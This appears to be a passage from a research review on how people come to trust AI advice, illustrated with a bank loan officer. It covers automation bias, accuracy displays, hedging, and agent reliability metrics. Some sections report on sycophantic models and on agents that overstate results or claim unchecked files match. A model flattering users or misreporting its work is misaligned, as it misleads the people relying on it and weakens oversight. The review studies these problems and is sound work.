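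In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. The methods they list as having no effect include explanations based on examples or important factors, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. But nearly all the studies had people decide before seeing the advice, because researchers need a first decision to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' rates. That procedure is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so over-reliance may well be worse in a bank where the recommendation is on the screen when the officer opens the file.

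A second opinion can also prompt people to think again, but it may make them too sceptical of the AI. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found in *Does More Advice Help?* that always showing people another person's opinion beside the AI's reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When people could choose whether to ask for the second opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without under-reliance rising. Raees and Papangelis describe a classification by Cabitza and colleagues in which keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is called "detrimental self-reliance". The loan officer in the worked example did this six times, so counting only her over-reliance would have missed almost half of her avoidable mistakes.

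### Telling people where a system is weak

An officer who knows that a model works for salaried applicants and fails for self-employed ones can follow it selectively. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system can supply that knowledge itself. The study's AI predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year and was right 80 per cent of the time. A second model, trained on the first one's mistakes, sorted people into groups and reported how accurate the AI was for "similar individuals". The 272 participants each judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

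| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Both also scored slightly above the 80 per cent that the AI would have achieved alone. Stating the overall accuracy does not show people which predictions to reject, and it made them follow the AI more often without significantly improving their scores.

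The case-by-case information helped people only to the extent that it was accurate. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with an appropriately low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, a low figure cut the odds that people followed the error by about 40 per cent when it was a confidence score and 45 per cent when it was the AI's accuracy for similar people. Misleadingly high figures raised those odds to 2.8 times the baseline for confidence scores and 1.9 times for accuracy for similar people. The net effect in this experiment was positive, but a system that was overconfident about most of its errors could leave people worse off than if it had shown no figures.

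Behzad and colleagues suggest that describing an AI's strengths and weaknesses calibrates trust slightly better than showing its confidence. But the two methods did not differ significantly, and the confidence group had the higher average score. It does seem to matter that the information varies from case to case.

General warnings appear to do less. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Some first learned that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly alter the AI's output. What people learned beforehand accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how closely their trust in each case matched the AI's performance, while the set of photographs they happened to see accounted for about 31 per cent.

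Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information, but the larger figure for experience is partly a product of how they measured calibration. Average trust was about 70 out of 100. If everyone gave roughly that rating whatever they saw, participants whose AI did badly would show a larger gap between trust and performance. The set of photographs accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out the correct diagnoses.

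### Automation bias among professionals

Most of these experiments used lay people, and experts might be harder to mislead. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated systems. Ventura and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip because the model raised no warning.

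Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted areas of the chest X-ray, which could be irrelevant to the disease when the model was biased.

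| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased models harmed clinicians' performance far more than the standard models improved it. The explanations pointed to the wrong parts of the image, which should have helped clinicians catch the bias, but showing them recovered only about two points, which could be chance. To catch the bias this way, a clinician has to know what a heat map means, look at it closely and be willing to overrule the AI because of it. A separate problem is that the map may not reflect how the model reached its output.

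Training does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. All the doctors had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without training.

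The timing of advice may matter to experts as it does to lay people. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. The AI's help came with explanations and confidence scores only sometimes. When the specialists used the AI to check work they had already done, their median performance was about 30 per cent better with the explanations than without them.

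This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but it comes from only eight people. The correct answers in that comparison also followed the same clinical standard as the AI's training data, so agreeing with the AI would tend to raise a specialist's score. Checking afterwards took longer, and most of the specialists preferred having help from the start.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

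In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how a model's stated accuracy affects people's reliance on it, before and after they see how it performs. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed dating would want to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent. The model made the same predictions for everyone. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. They then judged another 20 dates.

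Before that screen, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90 or 95 per cent accurate. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4 per cent. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. In the first, when people learned that the model had been right only 55 per cent of the time, a stated accuracy of 90 per cent rather than 60 no longer made a detectable difference. The stated figure still mattered when the model had been right every time. In the second, observed accuracy affected reliance whether the stated figure was 50 or 90 per cent. The stated figure also had some effect at every level of observed accuracy, even 55 per cent, perhaps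 because 50 and 90 per cent are further apart than 60 and 90.

Observed performance therefore seems to affect reliance more than stated performance, especially when the model does badly, though a supplier's figure never becomes entirely irrelevant. Ventura and colleagues read the wider literature the same way. However, Yin and colleagues did not directly compare the effects of observed and stated performance, and their participants learned the model's record from a single screen rather than by watching it succeed and fail. The screen also showed participants their own score, and many seem to have relied more on the model if it had beaten them. That rule is sensible when people can only choose whose answer to use, but it does not help them identify which of the model's answers to reject.

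Other experiments support the importance of a model's actual performance. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people trusted more accurate systems more, whatever explanations came with them. The systems' accuracy ranged from 3 to 97 per cent. Behzad and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which information about accuracy increased trust, but making the model easier to interpret did not reliably increase it. Neither the information nor the easier interpretation had more than a modest effect on how well people performed.

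Stated accuracy figures can also mislead people who do not know what to compare them with. Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trusted an AI that detected deceptive reviews more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss. When the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, the 50 per cent figure had almost no effect. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), however, guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly increase trust.

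### How trust recovers after errors

People often judge an AI harshly for its errors. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human predictions. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It can lead people to reject useful systems, because good systems make mistakes too. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the first ten cases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so an officer who gave up on the model after its first mistake would probably do so within ten applications.

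Trust usually recovers if the system goes on to perform well. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr and colleagues gave about 200 people 14 legal cases in sequence, with AI advice that was occasionally wrong. Reported trust fell after an error, whether early or late, and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. Raees and Papangelis likewise list a poor first impression among the things that harm appropriate reliance. Yin and colleagues describe a simulated factory study by Yu and colleagues in which users' trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did.

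These recoveries depend on users finding out when the system is right. The factory workers received feedback, but a loan officer gets it late. If the bank refuses a loan, she never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An early default can therefore damage her trust for a long time.

Letting people correct a system does not necessarily restore their trust either. According to Yin and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm if they could slightly adjust its predictions. But in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less than people who only watched it, whether or not its accuracy changed. Those who saw it improve were more likely to believe that it was using their corrections, but they did not trust it significantly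 more. Correcting errors may have made people notice how many there were.

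## How does a model's way of answering affect trust in it?

People tend to trust a chatbot more when its answers are long, come with an explanation or take their side, even though none of these makes an answer more likely to be right. People are more cautious when a chatbot admits uncertainty, but this caution reliably helps them only if the chatbot hedges mainly on the answers it gets wrong.

Suppose the bank gives its loan officer a chat assistant that answers questions about application files. She asks whether an applicant's income is stable, and it replies with three confident paragraphs. The screen shows no accuracy figure or list of factors, so it gives her only the wording to judge the answer by. Schlicker and colleagues would use the term "cues" for the answer's fluency, length and tone. These cues are always available and hard to miss, but they may have little to do with accuracy,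 because a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

### Longer answers inspire more confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate its confidence in an answer. Users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the words convey the model's confidence. In its two main experiments, three models, all now several generations old, answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, and 301 people read the answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

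Steyvers and colleagues measured whether people's estimates of the chance that an answer was right matched the model's accuracy (calibration), and whether people gave higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones (discrimination). If an assistant is right 55 per cent of the time, someone who gives every answer a 55 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

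When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers was less accurate than the models' internal confidence on both measures. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with only about 60 per cent for people's confidence. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half of them right. Someone who expected a model to do as well as usual would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why people could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

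The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, even though the answer was the same. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent of the time with no explanation.

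Training may lead models to write long answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and that people tend to prefer longer ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a chatbot adds an explanation or links to sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The last column of the table averages people's scores over the right and wrong answers.

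| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why people followed wrong answers so often. Explanations made people follow the assistant more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

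Both additions raised people's confidence in their final answers, including the wrong ones. Explanations also made people less curious. When the assistant was wrong, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28 per cent of the time if it also gave an explanation.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Sources can also increase trust without being read. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and the students Pal and colleagues interviewed said citations would overcome their reluctance to trust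 AI over human experts.

Contradictions in an explanation were a useful warning that the answer was wrong. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it did not. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. But the researchers had asked a model to defend the wrong answers, so contradictions may be rarer or more common when a model makes a mistake on its own.

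### Saying "I'm not sure"

In 2023, three of the same researchers tested whether a model should admit doubt in the first person. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answers without such phrases (75 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent) and was less willing to depend on it in future, but answered more questions correctly (73 per cent, compared with 64 per cent). An impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and these could have been due to chance.

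People without AI were right 74 per cent of the time, so the hedging mostly undid the harm of a bad assistant. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. The extra doubt helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right nine times out of ten, the same phrases would probably have turned people away from many correct answers.

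How much people rely on a model's answer depends heavily on its exact wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 per cent for "I'm sure it's". The figure was 68 per cent even for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. A developer could therefore change how much users rely on a model by changing its stock phrases, without changing its accuracy.

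### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the officer tells the assistant that an applicant looks like a bad risk and asks whether it agrees. If the assistant would also have agreed with the opposite view, she learns nothing about the applicant from its answer, but she may take it as a second opinion. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy."

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found sycophancy in all kinds of personal advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

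The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. People who got the endorsing version rated its ability 8 per cent higher and its integrity 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

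Nobody can mark advice about a private quarrel as correct or incorrect, so this experiment shows that trust changed but can't show whether accuracy did. Another of the experiments comes closer to testing both, because its 804 participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. By the forum's judgment, the flattering reply was inaccurate, but people still trusted it about 6 per cent more.

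These differences may overstate how much flattery increases trust. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap could reflect dislike of a harsh critic. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

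Telling people that advice came from AI did not reduce its influence on them. In the third experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much in both cases.

### Training models to be warm

A friendly tone need not change the content of an answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training models to be friendlier does harm. They fine-tuned five models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. For the examples, they took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same.

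After training on these replies, the models made more mistakes on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and about 11 when the user stated a false belief. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell, so a bank that checked only those tests could miss the problem.

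Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether users trusted the warm models more. Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence, because one of their experiments varied tone separately from agreement. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change people's trust in the chatbot's ability or their willingness to use it again, and it only modestly affected their trust in its integrity. Agreement seems to increase trust more than friendliness does, although a model trained to be friendly may also agree with users more.

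In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes the errors. They trained three models on conversations from the same type of source, with and without rewriting the replies to be warmer. Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones. One model's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

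To check whether the extra training itself did harm, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of their models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and mostly different models, so the extra training may have done more harm in their experiment.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. One of their tests checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. All three models scored lower on this test after training on uniformly warm replies than after training on replies whose tone suited the task. One model scored 22 per cent after the uniformly warm training and 51 per cent after the other. Warmth is probably not the only cause of the errors Ibrahim and colleagues found, but applying it to every answer seems to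 make models less honest under pressure.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that the kind of warmth matters. Its fine-tuned models became warmer and safer, but modestly less accurate on a general knowledge test.

### When agents report on their own work

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files or running programs, and then reports what it did. The user may see only this report, written by the system whose work she wants to judge, whereas with a chatbot she can at least compare the answer with the question.

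Models' reports on their own work can make it look better than it is. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, that models' write-ups of their research overstated their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a separate test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. One recurring fault was poor judgment about what is good enough to publish. The research had not succeeded, even though the agents produced finished papers and working code, which would normally suggest that it had.

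Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted by Jack Clark, argue that a confident wrong number from an agent is worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference". Suppose the bank's agent compares forty payslips with the incomes on the application forms. Four of the payslip files won't open, but the agent reports that all the incomes match. If the officer checks ten files at random, she has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If the agent had to list the figure from each payslip in its report, she would see the four gaps at once.

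### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should avoid sycophancy and express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, honesty includes calibration, which means that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI also wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. If warmth makes models less accurate, developers will find it harder to meet both goals.

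The documents state what the companies intend, but they don't show that the models comply. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from both companies, and in 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. Those models are now old, so the results can't show how often current ones flatter their users. Epoch AI's more recent finding suggests that overstatement remains a problem, at least in research reports, but it provides little evidence about ordinary conversations.

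### Making a model's manner informative

A model's expressions of doubt are useful if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose the bank's assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The table compares three ways it could hedge.

| How the assistant hedges | Hedged answers that are right | Other answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None to count | 80 of 100 (80%) |
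| On 25 answers at random | 20 of 25 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| On 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 10 of 25 (40%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |

Random hedging makes the officer doubt some answers for no reason. In the last row, the hedges show her where to spend her time, although the assistant is no more accurate than before.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what matching a model's wording to its internal confidence could achieve. They kept only the cases from their second experiment where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This simulation used existing data and did not test a live model that hedges this way. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace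 an answer they doubted. The officer is in a better position if each hedge comes with a link to the document that would settle the question.

A model can also vary its tone with the task. Shi and colleagues instructed one model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. It kept almost all its accuracy in mathematics and got its best score on trivia, whereas an instruction to be warm throughout cut its trivia score from 73 to 62 per cent. Even with the instruction that best reduced sycophancy, of those they tried, the model gave the sycophantic answer 89 per cent of the time on a test built to provoke it.

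Developers could overcorrect by training models to resist whatever users say. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at changing its answer when it should. The assistant should keep to its assessment if the officer merely repeats that an applicant is a bad risk, but reconsider if she points out that the payslip is two years old.

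## How can an AI system's reliability be demonstrated?

Developers can demonstrate that a system is reliable by testing it many times in conditions like those it will be used in and letting others check the results. An accuracy score alone is not enough, because it does not show whether the system would succeed again on the same task or how much harm its failures cause. Ruling out rare failures takes very many tests, and even a long record is weak evidence about a system that has since changed.

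### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the bank wants an agent to prepare loan files. It tests two candidates on 100 tasks, running each task five times. Each agent succeeds in 400 of its 500 runs, an accuracy of 80 per cent. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20. Agent B solves every task in four of the five runs. The bank can give Agent A the work it always gets right and leave the rest to staff. Agent B could fail on any file, so someone has to check them all.

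In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a score that measures an agent's consistency separately from its success rate. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. Because the term is squared, a task scores 1 whether the agent always solves it or always fails, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

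- Agent A: (80 × 1² + 20 × (−1)²) / 100 = 1
- Agent B: (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. This measure is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of runs scores at least 0.81, however its failures are spread.

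Inconsistency also has an advantage. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions and Agent B's errors are independent, the bank could run it three times and take the majority answer, which would be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent of the time. This would not improve Agent A's accuracy, because it gives the same answer on every run.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues drew from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill. They measure these dimensions with twelve scores.

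| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task | They run each task several times and compare the outcomes, the actions taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Whether it still works when conditions change | They reword the instructions, rename data fields or make tools fail, then compare its accuracy with normal |
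| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it will fail | They compare its stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | A language model reads the record of each run and grades any violations |

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that misfiled a document (a minor violation) in 4 per cent of tasks would score 0.99, the same as an agent that leaked an applicant's bank details (a severe one) in 1 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

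Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. Each agent did every task five times, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed at random.

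Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

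Two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and 26 customer service tasks is a small sample. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might have changed the results. Where they could, they set the models to produce as little random variation as possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. Developers have since released stronger models.

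### Measuring confidence calibration

Predictability requires both calibration and discrimination, which researchers measure separately. To measure calibration, they group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They subtract the result from 1, so a perfect score is 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and find how often the right one had higher confidence, counting ties as half.

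The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1, so higher is better. A model's expected score is best when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, so overstating confidence does not improve it.

The table applies all three measures to assistants that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

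| What the assistant states | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence in every answer | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% confidence in every answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 40% confidence in 25 answers (10 right) and 93% in 75 (70 right) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Only the last assistant helps a loan officer decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The confidence of such models has become a better guide to how often they fail, but not to which attempts failed.

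These measures depend on an accurate answer key. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The agents' calibration was much better on those 26 tasks than on all 50, because the faulty key had made agents look overconfident by marking some confident, correct answers as wrong.

### Asking easy questions many times

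*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

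The table compares that score with accuracy on a single try for five of the models. The last column shows what the strict score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
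| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small differences in accuracy become large when a task has to go right every time. The models still did better than they would have if their errors had been independent, because their failures clustered on particular questions, as Agent A's do. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

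Wrong answers clustered in ways that were hard to predict. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. A bank that tests one version of a question therefore learns less about the others than it might think. Misreading a picture caused 73 per cent of wrong answers, so an agent that reads scanned payslips may be less reliable than its results on text suggest.

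Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so models probably fail less often on ordinary easy tasks. The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. People answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and did not try the variants.

Recent releases have improved quickly on this test. On the strict measure, scores rose from 49.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 per cent for its successor, and from 83.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues found slow progress, but that may no longer be true for simple questions. Kelly and colleagues did not test agents on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

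### What a 50 per cent success rate leaves out

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI agent, and fit a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. This horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them much faster than people do.

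*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to METR (2026), time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the measure in March 2025. Even so, a model with a ten-hour horizon would probably fail about half of ten-hour tasks.

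The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post from August 2025, gave METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which is 5.5 times shorter. METR's curve is logistic, so the logarithm of the odds of success falls steadily with the logarithm of the task length. On that curve, GPT-5's horizon at 99 per cent success would be about 280 times shorter than at 50 per cent, or about 30 seconds.

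That last figure is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The curve's shape is therefore wrong in part of the range the calculation covers. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates.

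A 50 per cent success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is more like Agent A or Agent B. GPT-5 was between the two. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on how serious its failures are and whether someone can catch them. A programmer may welcome an assistant that fails half the time if she can quickly see when it has failed. METR notes that when failures are serious and hard to detect, automating a task may only be worthwhile if the success rate is 98 per cent or more. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

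### How many clean trials are enough

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail in use, and simple arithmetic shows how often. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

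(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

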